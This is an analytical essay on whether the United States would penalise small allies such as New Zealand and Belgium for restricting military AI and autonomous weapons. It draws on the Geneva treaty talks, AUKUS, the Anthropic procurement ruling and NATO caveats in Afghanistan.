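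About 30 New Zealanders returned to California for the next Project Convergence exercise in February and March 2025. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) described simulated battles in which soldiers tried out robotics and autonomous systems, among other technologies. According to New Zealand Army planning papers, which the New Zealand Defence Force (2025) later released with many redactions, the contingent was to connect its sensors to the shared picture of an Australian brigade and a multinational division, and to the networks that direct those formations' weapons, including anti-drone weapons. A restriction on assistance would have to cover this work, because its purpose was to help allied weapons find their targets.

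In February 2025 New Zealand also signed on to Project Overmatch, the US Navy's effort to connect its forces, without announcing it. The government said this was usual, RNZ (2025) reported. For Project Convergence in 2026, the New Zealand Defence Force (2026) planned to send about 50 people, some of them to operate ground robots and drones. It planned to use one drone to test "autonomous terminal guidance with a human operator/decision maker". In terminal guidance, a weapon steers itself into its target in the last stage of flight. Because a person would make the decision, the drone probably falls just outside the Cabinet's definition of an autonomous weapon.

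New Zealand's experience since 2021 is therefore evidence against the warning, but weaker evidence than it looks, because the academics were writing about leadership and New Zealand did not lead for most of that time. It supported UN resolutions, endorsed Washington's preferred declaration and let its own expert group lapse. Its boldest step came in November 2026, when it joined six other states in proposing treaty negotiations in Geneva. That conference ended on 21 November, too recently for any reprisal to be visible yet.

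The New Zealand Defence Force (2024) told someone who had requested its reports on Exercise Autonomous Warrior 2024 that it had neither taken part in the exercise nor observed it. It gave no reason. New Zealand may not have been invited, or it may have stayed away to save money.

Money certainly affected New Zealand's part in Project Convergence. After a planning conference in Texas in June 2024, an army officer listed the risks to its participation. One was missing American deadlines for approving equipment, a process that required New Zealand to hand over technical data. Another was failing to get enough of its own new radios and network equipment, without which there was "little value in participating". The officer advised the army to withdraw early if it could not contribute properly, and to ask to return the next time. New Zealand went, but it dropped a planned trial of a shared data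 store because nobody had found the funding. The legible parts of the papers don't suggest that its views on autonomous weapons caused any difficulty.

The exercises have also given the United States more to withhold. When New Zealanders operate beside American forces, they use American networks open to partners, and the United States governs that access, the New Zealand Defence Force (2025) explained in September. The defence force says New Zealand fully controls what its own battle management system sends to American ones. New Zealand can therefore refuse to share data, but it cannot prevent the United States from cutting off its access. Losing that access would hurt more now than in 2021, because New Zealand's army has spent several years learning to work through those networks.

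### Staying out of AUKUS

New Zealand is still deciding whether to join Pillar II of AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States. Pillar II covers cooperation on advanced technology, including AI and autonomous systems, and is open to additional countries. Pillar I will supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, which New Zealand's law would bar from its ports.

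The New Zealand Ministry of Defence's *AUKUS Pillar II update and next steps* (2025) includes an October 2024 briefing from officials to Winston Peters, the foreign minister, and Judith Collins, the defence minister. The officials were studying whether Pillar II's technologies were consistent with New Zealand's disarmament policy and preparing a more detailed analysis of the risks of staying out. Those risks included harm to relations with close partners, to interoperability, to New Zealand's access to important equipment and to its ability to contribute credibly to regional defence. The ministry blacked out much of the surrounding text, so readers can't tell how serious officials thought the risks were or whether they saw a conflict with disarmament policy.

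New Zealand could lose interoperability with Australia even if no ally punished it, because Australia's forces would have Pillar II equipment that New Zealand's lacked. The loss would be the same whether its government stayed out of Pillar II because of autonomous weapons or to save money.

By July 2025 New Zealand officials had held two rounds of talks with the AUKUS countries in Canberra and were narrowing down possible projects. They had no funding because ministers had not decided to join, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Defence's *AUKUS Pillar II* (2025). New Zealand was meanwhile planning purchases that resemble Pillar II's priorities. *Is NZ defence and intelligence policy aligning with AUKUS* (Macaulay, 2026) points to proposals for long-range surveillance drones, costing NZ$100–300 million, and space systems, costing NZ$300–600 million. Macaulay warns that feeding surveillance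 into allied networks can create lasting dependence and leave a country less free to decide for itself. New Zealand might therefore stay formally outside AUKUS and still be badly harmed if an ally refused to share data.

The general election of 7 November 2026 did not settle whether New Zealand will join Pillar II of AUKUS. Christopher Luxon's centre-right coalition, which has been open to joining, won 65 seats, one short of a majority, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Zealand election final results leave Luxon's coalition one seat short*. Labour has ruled out joining either pillar, and its likely partners, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori, oppose AUKUS altogether. Opportunity, a centrist party, holds the balance of power. The Lowy Institute's *The power broker in New Zealand’s election has no foreign policy* (2026) noted that the party still had not published a foreign policy days before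 the vote.

Luxon dropped a campaign promise not to work with Opportunity and opened talks with the party. Oliver (2026) wrote in *Kingmaker or spoiler?* on 30 November that a new government was unlikely before the new year. Luxon remains in office as caretaker. Whoever governs will still depend on the American-led security system in the Pacific, and the Lowy Institute's *New Zealand’s foreign policy could change* (2026) predicted that the result would affect the tone of foreign policy more than its direction.

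### What happened in Geneva

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026 to review the treaty. Beforehand, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations. In a video message to the conference, he asked for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

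The proposal failed because the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The United States wanted voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covered autonomous weapons, JURIST reported. The conference instead gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. States will decide after that whether it should be binding.

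The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that others might see the glass as half empty. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also quoted the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, which criticized the "watered-down mandate", and reported that advocacy groups blamed Russia more than anyone else for the obstruction. That helped New Zealand and Belgium, whose disagreement with the United States was less conspicuous because Russia was on the American side.

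They were also far from alone. By the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that favoured a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Even more have voted for resolutions on the subject in the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass them. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), 164 states voted in favour in the Assembly's disarmament committee in 2023, 161 in 2024 and 156 in 2025, when five voted against and eight abstained. The group counted 163 states in favour in 2026.

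Voting for one of these resolutions committed a small ally to little. The 2023 resolution mainly requested a report from the secretary-general, and the United Nations record of the vote does not list the United States among the countries that opposed it or abstained. The 2025 resolution went further and called on the Geneva group to complete the elements of an instrument, with a view to future negotiations. The United States could tolerate such resolutions because it could still block a treaty in Geneva. Human Rights Watch (2024) accused it, along with India, Israel and Russia, of exploiting the consensus rule to do so.

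The consensus rule in Geneva may also have protected the small allies from pressure. The United States had no need to threaten Belgium or New Zealand over a proposal it could defeat by objecting. It did write to its allies to keep them out of the nuclear ban negotiations, which a majority in the General Assembly could start without the nuclear powers. The recent votes suggest that a majority might start similar negotiations on autonomous weapons if the Geneva group fails again in 2028. New Zealand's ministers kept that option open in 2021 when they agreed to work in other credible forums. Supporting a treaty could become riskier for an ally if negotiations move to the General Assembly.

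### Belgium, the Netherlands and Norway

Belgium was the only NATO member among the seven. It was the first country to outlaw anti-personnel mines, in 1995, and cluster munitions, in 2006, but it started more cautiously on autonomous weapons. In July 2018 its Chamber of Representatives passed a resolution calling for a ban, including on use by Belgium's own forces. Unlike a law, the resolution does not bind the armed forces. The government has since called for binding rules at talks in Geneva.

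Belgium has more alliance access to lose than most countries because it hosts NATO's political and military headquarters. There is no sign that any ally reduced Belgium's part in the alliance's work because of the resolution or the Geneva proposal. But moving the headquarters would hurt every other member too, so Belgium's experience may not be a good guide to what a less central country could expect.

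The Netherlands and Norway did not join the seven. In 2022 both had co-authored a working paper with Finland, France, Germany, Spain and Sweden that proposed outlawing weapons that operate entirely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulating the others. The proposal resembles New Zealand's two-part policy, but it carried little risk for the Netherlands or Norway because France and Germany had also backed it. The following year the Netherlands hosted the first international summit on responsible military AI, in The Hague, which gave the United States a platform to present its own approach, a voluntary declaration that New Zealand later endorsed.

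Neither country appears to have lost anything by taking these positions. Both remain deeply involved in allied military work. The Netherlands hosts a headquarters that uses Maven, and Norway is a partner in building more facilities for American forces. But neither has asked an ally to change anything, so their experience is weak evidence of what a country would lose by imposing a firmer restriction.

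### The neutral comparison

Austria and Ireland belong to the European Union but not to NATO, so they have no American security guarantee to lose. If fear of Washington were holding allies back, these two should be noticeably bolder. Austria has been somewhat bolder. It put forward the 2024 UN resolution with 27 co-sponsors and has done much of the organising that the Canterbury academics imagined New Zealand might do.

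In November 2026, however, both countries asked for the same thing as Belgium and New Zealand. The split over nuclear weapons was different. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, which had already lost its American security guarantee, joined the treaty banning them, but no NATO member did. The Belgian government evidently thought that proposing limits on autonomous weapons would do it less harm than joining the nuclear ban. If it misjudged Washington's reaction, it could easily drop a proposal in Geneva. Belgium is only one of 32 NATO members, though, and the other 31 may have held back because they feared Washington's reaction, wanted the weapons, or expected the proposal to fail.

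### What secrecy could hide

There is no public record of any of these four allies being penalized over autonomous weapons. For New Zealand, the released documents are fairly strong evidence that it has not suffered a large loss of access. If the United States had excluded its forces from exercises as it did in 1985, the defence force could not have sent 30 people to California in 2025 or planned to send 50 the next year.

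Smaller losses would be much easier to hide. The 2024 planning paper lists four risks to New Zealand's participation in Project Convergence, and the defence force blacked out two of them completely. It also withheld its lessons from that year's exercise, saying they would reveal its tactics (New Zealand Defence Force, 2024). New Zealand law allows officials to withhold information that another government gave them in confidence, and they used this provision in both the exercise papers and the AUKUS briefings. It would cover a private American complaint, but the withholding isn't evidence of one, since the same provisions would cover details of radios and frequencies.

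New Zealand joined Project Overmatch without telling the public, and the United States is no more open, as Hegseth's classified memo on Canada showed. So New Zealand could presumably lose its place in the project without the public being told.

New Zealand may also have a restriction that it has not made public. A requester asked its defence force what safeguards kept the country's information out of nuclear-capable or lethal autonomous weapons systems. The defence force replied that it draws up national caveats, which are limits on what its people may do in a multinational mission, and does not publish them. Its lawyers write these for each activity to ensure compliance with New Zealand law. If some of the caveats forbid staff to help autonomous weapons find targets, New Zealand already has an assistance restriction and has kept its access. If none do, its personnel have been working on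 allied targeting networks with no specific rule beyond the general law.

The documents also cannot show which restrictions governments considered but dropped because they expected an ally to object. New Zealand's ministers had seen their partners' plans when they chose a policy that left their own forces and those partners free to continue. Concern about how partners would react to a stricter policy may have influenced that choice, even if no partner ever penalized New Zealand.

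## Would the United States punish a restriction on military AI?

As far as the public record shows, no ally has barred American autonomous weapons from its territory or forbidden its staff to help aim them, so the United States has never had to respond to such a restriction. The New Zealand case alone is a poor guide, because the same administration treated Spain far more gently two years later. A forecast has to be based on what distinguished such cases and how closely a limit on military AI would resemble the ones that drew punishment.

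### Five conditions

How the United States responds to a restriction depends mostly on whether the restriction hampers American operations, whether it forces American officials to disclose something, whether other allies could copy it, whether the United States can replace what the ally provides, and whether the ally is easy to punish.

Harm to operations mattered less than one might expect. Spain disrupted US operations the most and received complaints, while New Zealand, whose harbours the US Navy hardly needed, drew a harsher response. Disclosure mattered more, as the 1988 quarrel over Denmark notifying visiting ships of its nuclear ban showed. The reason American officials gave most openly in 1985 was fear that other allies would imitate New Zealand. Fear of imitation also most easily explains American warnings to Sweden over the nuclear ban treaty, since Sweden neither owned nor hosted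 nuclear weapons.

The United States could store its cluster munitions somewhere other than Norway, so it had little reason to quarrel with Norway's ban. It could also do without New Zealand's ports, so it lost little by punishing New Zealand. An ally that supplies nothing essential therefore gives less offence, but it has less protection if the United States does take offence. Whether the United States punishes such an ally probably depends on how much it fears that other allies will copy the restriction.

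Washington can punish an ally more easily when it supplies more of that ally's benefits directly. It can stop intelligence sharing, exercises and arms sales on its own, but it would need the agreement of every other member to remove a country from NATO.

These conditions come from only about half a dozen cases, too few to tell how much weight each condition should carry. The conditions are more useful for ranking restrictions than for predicting how Washington will respond to any one of them.

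### What Washington now wants from military AI

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive permits autonomous weapons as long as people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Pentagon has never clearly defined that phrase, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The review process also checks that a weapon works as intended, stays within a set area, resists tampering and allows people to stop it. New Zealand's ministers asked for something similar in 2021. While these rules last, an ally that wants human oversight is largely asking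 the United States to keep its own policy.

The administration has been loosening its approach to military AI since January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a new AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). He told commanders that moving too slowly was a greater danger than using AI that did not behave exactly as intended. He set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any rule that Congress has not written into law. He also barred AI models whose usage policies might limit lawful military applications, and gave officials 180 days to write "any lawful use" terms into contracts for AI services.

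The strategy mentions allies in one sentence, in which Hegseth promises to draw on their access, capabilities, investments and insights. He also instructs Pentagon budget officials to review the funding of any exercise that does not meaningfully use AI and autonomous systems, which may affect allies more. If a small ally hosted an exercise but banned autonomous weapons from it, the Americans might stay away to protect their budget, and the ally would lose the training even though nobody had decided to punish it.

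In June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year. Trump also ordered agencies to make sure that no "commercial entity or adversary" could disable or alter AI on which American forces depend. An ally is neither, so the order does not cover a government that withdraws its radar data or closes a server on its soil. The White House's public summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), refers more broadly to any entity, "commercial or otherwise". Only the order binds officials, but the summary may be closer to how the White House thinks about the problem.

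The memorandum also directs American intelligence agencies to give priority to collecting intelligence on foreign AI "governance and policies" that threaten American security or competitiveness, and directs the State Department to plan how to work with allies against such threats. Trump presumably had China in mind, since he describes allies as recipients of the findings. But the text does not exempt allies' own rules from the collection.

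One possible change to the directive could unintentionally widen the dispute. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* that the Pentagon should count software as an autonomous weapon when it can choose targets and direct drones by itself. Allied governments use nearly the same definition as the Americans. If they also adopted the wider reading, a ban written for drones could cover the software that runs shared headquarters. In March the Pentagon made Palantir's Maven a permanent programme and, in effect, the central software in its command network. Bondar and Mande worry about allied governments refusing a particular company's product, but their remedy is for the American military to own the software. They do not propose pressuring the ally.

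Visiting American forces will also bring far more autonomous weapons. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026 to put the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Its planners intend to name a commander by 7 January 2027 and begin operating by 1 October, according to a memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A territorial ban that would have excluded a few experimental drones in 2021 could exclude ordinary visiting units by the end of the decade. New Zealand's nuclear ban grew in the same way, from a rule about certain weapons into one that kept out every American warship.

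Congress has been more cautious than the administration. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the human-judgment rule into law, require records of how weapons select their targets, and forbid the use of AI in decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The text came largely from Democrats, and the Republican majority accepted it. If Congress enacts it, the administration will find it harder to call an ally hostile for insisting on human approval, and the records would give a host government roughly the information it would want.

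The United States has become less willing to join even voluntary international statements on military AI. It endorsed the text from the 2024 summit on responsible military AI in Seoul. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a non-binding declaration, including Britain, France, Germany and Canada, but the United States and China did not. The United States also opposes a binding treaty in Geneva, so an ally that wants international limits has little common ground with it, but that ally would not be the only one.

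### The Anthropic ruling

The Pentagon has already punished one organisation for limiting how American forces may use AI, though it was a company rather than a state. Anthropic had refused to lift its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. On 27 February and 3 March 2026 Trump and Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products permanently. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even outside military work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). The judge called the government's record justifying these measures "slim". In August the court found them to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

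An appeals court in Washington was hearing a separate challenge to a designation under another law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In April, the judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the challenge. Their order, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), treated the dispute as a matter of how the Pentagon obtains AI in wartime. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that two of the three judges suggested at a hearing in May that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the company might justify the designation.

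On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", because weighing the risks of a new technology was part of his job (Krumins, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree, since it has overturned pro-government panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

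The company's position resembles an ally's. Anthropic was willing to supply its software but not to help with two uses of it, which is effectively an assistance restriction. The government's response went well beyond finding another supplier. Its ban on unrelated business does nothing to make the Pentagon's software safer and was most likely meant to warn other companies. Shultz used the same reasoning about New Zealand in 1985. The Arms Control Association called the measures "unprecedented coercive actions". In June Trump made this a general rule by ordering agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his AI policy. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets the order as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

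The differences between Anthropic's restrictions and an ally's are at least as important. The judges worried that a vendor's product inside American systems might not do what the government wanted, but an ally's law on its own officers gives it no such control over American software. Anthropic's terms would have applied to American forces everywhere, whereas an ally's rule applies only within its borders or to its own staff. The Pentagon could also turn to other AI companies, but it cannot buy another radar site beside the Russian border. American officers work every day with conditions that allies place on data, including the tags in NATO's version of Maven.

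The ruling has little legal bearing on allies. It concerns how much discretion a defense secretary has over purchasing, and an administration needs no court's approval to shorten an exercise or hold back an intelligence report. The case is good evidence that the administration resents anyone else setting conditions on lawful military use, but weak evidence of how it would treat a country it needs.

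The supplier rules could still hurt an ally indirectly. Suppose a small state forbade its companies to provide software for autonomous weapons. Those companies could not honestly sign an "any lawful use" contract, and Trump's order to end contracts also covers subcontracts. The state's defence industry would lose American business even if the US government made no decision about the alliance.

### Pressure on allies since 2019

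American governments have also threatened allies directly. The disputes most similar to one over military software concerned Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. From 2019 American officials pressed allies to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks, fearing that China could use the equipment to spy. In February 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo warned that the United States would be unable to share information with countries that put Huawei equipment in their critical systems. The American ambassador in Berlin gave the German government a similar warning the next month.

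In January 2020 Britain admitted Huawei to the less sensitive parts of its network despite the American threat to intelligence sharing. Pompeo, visiting London two days later, said that intelligence cooperation would continue. In May the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. In July Britain, citing those restrictions, banned new purchases of the company's 5G equipment and ordered operators to remove what they had by 2027. Rebels in the governing party had also been pushing for a ban. The threat to intelligence sharing had not been enough by itself, and the chip restrictions did more. If a government restricted military AI, the United States might likewise put more effective pressure on it through licences, chips and software updates than through threats to intelligence sharing.

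Washington had a security reason to share less with countries that used Huawei equipment, because it feared the equipment would expose its secrets. That reason doesn't apply to a state that requires an officer to approve each shot, because the requirement exposes no secrets.

Ukraine, a partner without a treaty guarantee, lost access to American arms and intelligence for about a week in March 2025. President Volodymyr Zelensky and Trump quarrelled at the White House on 28 February. The United States paused arms deliveries on 3 March and confirmed on 5 March that it had paused intelligence sharing. It also suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images supplied through an American government programme. On 11 March Ukraine accepted Washington's proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States restored both arms and intelligence the same day.

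Few allies depend on the United States as heavily as Ukraine, which relies on US data in its war. But a state that requires human approval of every shot may rely on the extra seconds that a neighbour's radar gives its operators, and it could lose them if the United States paused intelligence sharing as it did with Ukraine in March 2025.

At NATO's summit in The Hague in June 2025, Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, refused to commit to spending 5 per cent of national income on defence and security, the target that the other allies accepted. Trump said he would make Spain pay twice as much through trade, and in October he suggested that NATO should perhaps expel Spain. Both threats were hard to carry out, because the European Union negotiates trade for all its members and NATO's treaty has no procedure for expulsion.

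Early in 2026 Spain refused to let the United States use the bases at Rota and Morón for attacks on Iran. In March Trump threatened to cut off all trade with Spain. The immediate military consequence was that American refuelling aircraft moved elsewhere, although refusing a base in wartime hampers American operations more directly than most rules on AI would.

The cuts the United States actually made in 2026 were to meetings and exercises with Canada and to a drill in South Korea. An American president can stop these alone, restart them later and lose little in the meantime. A state that angered Washington over AI would probably lose the same kinds of activity first, along with places in technical working groups and perhaps access to networks. American grievances ranged from budgets to a war with Iran, and a government already in a dispute over one of them would take a larger risk by also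 restricting military AI.

### How the four kinds of restriction compare

The table scores each kind of restriction on the five conditions. The scores are judgments based on the cases above, and they assume a small ally with ordinary relations with Washington.

| Condition | Own-force restriction | Territorial restriction | Assistance restriction | Treaty advocacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hampers American operations | Little, unless national forces protect American ones | Much, and more as autonomous weapons spread | Somewhat; much if the ally's data is unique | Not until a treaty binds the United States |
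| Forces disclosure | No | Yes, if the state checks each system; otherwise no | Partly, because the state must learn where its data goes | No |
| Others could copy it | Yes, at little cost to Washington | Yes, at high cost to Washington | Yes, and perhaps in secret | Many states already have |
| The United States can replace what it loses | Usually | Often, but not near an adversary | Often not, for data from exposed places | It loses nothing yet |
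| The ally is easy to punish | Fairly, through arms sales | Fairly, through exercises and planning | Very, through the same shared networks | Not easily, among so many supporters |
| Chance of punishment | Low | High with checks, moderate without | Moderate, and mostly out of sight | Low for now |

Restrictions on a state's own forces score low mainly because Washington has no secret to protect and little to lose. A law that left a shared air base only partly defended would bring complaints, as Miyaoka's objection implies, but complaints about inadequate forces are long-standing in NATO and have rarely led to more than speeches. However, a state that buys American weapons may need to know exactly what their software does before it can apply its own law, and would then have to ask for disclosure.

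Territorial restrictions carry the most risk, because they harm American operations, require disclosure and are easy for other allies to copy. Germany, Japan and Italy host large American forces, and Washington would have to consider what the same rule would do there, as it did with New Zealand in 1985. A small state would be better placed than New Zealand in one respect. The United States had a worldwide policy of silence about nuclear weapons long before New Zealand asked about them, but it has announced no such policy on autonomous weapons. In June 2026 Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth whether, and how regularly, the Pentagon briefs allies on autonomous weapons that it fields in their territory or moves through it. If it does, a host could learn a good deal without asking for anything new. If the Pentagon chooses silence, any host government that promises its voters a ban will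 be unable to confirm that American forces are following it, as Denmark was with nuclear weapons.

Gallego also warned that an accident with a hastily fielded weapon could lead a host country to restrict American access, bases or overflights, and that an adversary might try to cause such an accident for that reason. The United States would find it much harder to punish a ban that followed the death of local civilians than one a party had promised in an election. After the Thule crash of 1968, Washington negotiated a new agreement with Denmark within months. Harsh treatment after an accident would also look worse in every other host country, and those are the countries the United States would worry might copy the ban.

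A state that restricts its assistance to allied military AI risks a quiet response in kind. If it withholds radar data from allied autonomous weapons, the Pentagon could send it less data in return and describe the change as routine, without publicly accusing it of anything. The risk is lower for a state whose sensors cover areas no one else can monitor, because the Pentagon would lose by escalating. But a state like New Zealand, whose army has spent years learning to work through American networks, would lose more from such an exchange than the United States would.

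Treaty advocacy scores low as long as the United States can block a treaty in Geneva. It would score higher if supporters moved negotiations to the UN General Assembly.

### Did punishing New Zealand deter anyone?

American officials wanted the punishment of New Zealand to discourage other allies, and no other ally has passed a law like New Zealand's. If the punishment did deter them, Washington has a strong reason to punish the first ally that seriously restricts military AI.

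The objection is that most allies cannot have been deterred from passing a law like New Zealand's, because they never intended to pass one. Norway and Denmark were content with the bans they already had, Britain had its own nuclear weapons, and West Germany relied on American ones.

The absence of imitators is strong evidence of deterrence only if one already believes that other allies were tempted to copy New Zealand. If fifteen allies each had an independent 2 per cent chance of copying it had Washington done nothing, the chance that none would do so is about 74 per cent. Effective deterrence would raise that to 100 per cent, so the absence of imitators would only slightly favour deterrence. If each ally had a 10 per cent chance, the figure without punishment would be about 21 per cent, and the absence of imitators would favour deterrence by nearly five to one.

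The punishment of New Zealand deterred only a few allies from adopting anti-nuclear measures. The CIA considered Australia the serious risk, and Kim Beazley, Australia's defence minister during the dispute, thought the punishment had worked there and in Japan. His testimony deserves weight because he saw the pressure inside his own party. But other allies adopted anti-nuclear measures after New Zealand was punished. In February 1987, six months after Shultz's letter, Filipinos approved a constitution that commits the country to freedom from nuclear weapons "consistent with the national interest", although the United States had two of its largest overseas bases there. The following year, Spain wrote a nuclear ban into a treaty and the Danish parliament passed its resolution on visiting ships.

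None of these allies insisted for long on judging each ship, so the punishment may have influenced the form of their rules more than the decision to have them. Even that is uncertain, because Norway had settled on assuming that visiting ships complied, without asking, in 1975, ten years before the United States punished anybody.

The record contains one suspended guarantee (New Zealand's), one set of threats against Denmark that the Danish government had partly requested, and one letter to Sweden, which then changed course for several possible reasons. None of these cases concerned AI. The claim that punishment deters allies from restricting weapons rests mainly on New Zealand's case and on a guess about what Australia would otherwise have done.

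Also, punishing one ally deters others only if they know about it. Shultz announced his decision to reporters in Manila, and Trump and Hegseth punished Anthropic in full view of its competitors. But Hegseth's memo on Canada was classified, and other allies would not learn of a quiet cut in data sharing unless somebody leaked it. Washington would probably respond publicly to an AI restriction if it mainly feared that other allies would copy it, and quietly if it only wanted to work around an awkward partner. A quiet response would be easier for the partner to survive.

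### When access is worth less

A US threat to cut off an ally's access over AI is also weaker if the ally expects to lose that access for other reasons, because giving way on AI would then protect less. Ukraine lost US intelligence in 2025 after a televised argument, and Canada lost joint exercises in a dispute about spending.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that access is worth 100 and a restriction on AI carries a 20 per cent chance of losing it. If there is also a 5 per cent chance of losing it over something unrelated, the restriction lowers the expected value of access by 95 per cent of 20, or 19. If the unrelated risk rises to 40 per cent, the restriction lowers it by only 12, because in many of the cases where the restriction would end access, the state would have lost it anyway.

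This argument holds if American behaviour is erratic, but not if it is transactional. An administration that trades access for obedience may also punish more readily. If the chance of losing access over AI doubled to 40 per cent, the expected loss would be 24, higher than at the start, even with the larger unrelated risk. The week-long pause in Ukraine looks transactional, since access returned on the day of the concession. The Canadian cuts look less transactional, because American officials complained about rhetoric as well as spending and did not say what would end the dispute.

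Doubt about the United States has so far pushed allies towards having more weapons of their own. Denmark and Norway have begun talking to France about nuclear deterrence, and five states beside or near Russia have left the landmine treaty. These governments may care less about American disapproval than they did ten years ago, but they are also less likely to want limits on autonomous weapons. The states freest to restrict military AI are probably those that feel safe, have other partners and do not rely on American data, and few small allies meet all three conditions.

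## What terms would lower the cost of restricting military AI?

A small state that restricts military AI can provoke its allies less by choosing the terms carefully. Earlier disputes over weapons produced six kinds of bargain that a government could try again, though some work better than others for software.

| Bargain | The small state keeps | The ally keeps | How to check it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
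| Not asking | A public rule | Secrecy about its weapons | Nobody can | A visible accident exposes it |
| Interoperability clause | A ban on its own forces | The state's staff and bases | Records of who approved what | Nobody agrees on what counts as help |
| National caveat | A veto over what its people do | A contingent with known limits | Oversight from home | It causes delay, or officers ignore it |
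| Exemption for defensive systems | Its ship and base defences | A partner that can protect itself | A list of systems and settings | Updates and new uses widen it |
| Compensating contribution | Some goodwill | Troops, sensors or money | Both sides can see it | The ally accepts it and still objects |
| Joint action | Company | One rule to adapt to instead of several | Partners compare practice | The group settles for its weakest version |

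### Not asking

Norway could assume that visiting warships carried no nuclear weapons because a warhead stays out of sight in a ship's magazine, but autonomous drones operate in the open. If a host government assumed that allied drones always wait for a person's approval before attacking, one mistaken attack on a fishing boat during an exercise would show the public that the assumption was wrong.

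Not asking about autonomous weapons would also earn a host less goodwill than not asking about nuclear arms did in the 1980s, because the United States has no declared policy of silence about autonomous weapons to protect. The host could instead ask for a general promise, like the one Spain got from the American ambassador about flights carrying nuclear arms. The ally could promise in a letter that visiting units will keep a person in charge of every attack while they are in the country. The host still couldn't verify this, but a software update wouldn't make the letter out of date, because it would cover how the units use their equipment.

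### An interoperability clause

Article 21 of the cluster munitions convention has rarely faced a hard case, because American forces have hardly used the weapon since the convention took effect. A similar clause for AI would face one immediately, since allied headquarters already use targeting software. Its drafters would have to define "assist" by naming the permitted acts, such as refuelling or sharing radar warnings, and the forbidden ones, such as setting an ally's weapon to choose its own human targets.

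In one respect, compliance would be easier to check than it is for cluster shells, because a network can record which user approved which target. But if the ally runs the network, it also holds the records. The clause would probably fail first over acts that neither list mentions. For example, an officer who confirms that the vehicle on the screen is a truck has not approved an attack, but an attack may follow within seconds.

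### National caveats in Afghanistan

National caveats are narrower because each applies to a single operation. The best evidence of their drawbacks comes from NATO's war in Afghanistan, where dozens of countries sent troops to the NATO-led International Security Assistance Force on conditions that each government set.

Some governments kept their soldiers in one region. Others forbade offensive operations, or work at night or in snow. Each contingent also had an officer who held the "red card", the right to refuse an order from the multinational commander. *Comparing Caveats*, by Saideman and Auerswald, draws on about 85 interviews with officials and officers, and cites NATO generals who put the number of known restrictions, or caveats, between 50 and 80. The figure is rough, partly because scholars disagree on what a caveat is, according to *Conceptualizing caveats for political research*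 (2018). Commanders discovered some restrictions only when a contingent declined a task, and more than one commander called these unstated caveats "insidious".

Saideman and Auerswald rated the caveats of the 16 countries that had more than 500 soldiers in Afghanistan in December 2009. Belgium, Germany, Italy, Romania, Spain and Turkey had tight caveats. Britain, Denmark, Poland and the United States had loose ones. The other six fell in between, though Canada and France loosened theirs over time. Seven of the eight countries they classed as having coalition governments imposed significant limits, because the less willing parties wanted conditions in return for their support. Small European democracies usually have coalition governments, so caveats on AI would be a familiar compromise for them.

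The caveats slowed NATO down and sometimes put its soldiers in danger. In the spring of 2006 a Norwegian team was attacked during a riot in Meymana, in the north-west. The Norwegians were outgunned, but caveats prevented nearby contingents, chiefly the Germans, from leaving their own areas to help. British troops eventually sent a relief force, and a senior American general called the episode "a near thing", according to Auerswald and Saideman's *NATO at War* (2014), the opening chapter of a book on the operation. After a large prison break in 2008, French advisers and their Afghan battalion arrived about a day late because they needed permission from Paris. When Afghan battalions with German advisers left the north, the advisers stayed behind.

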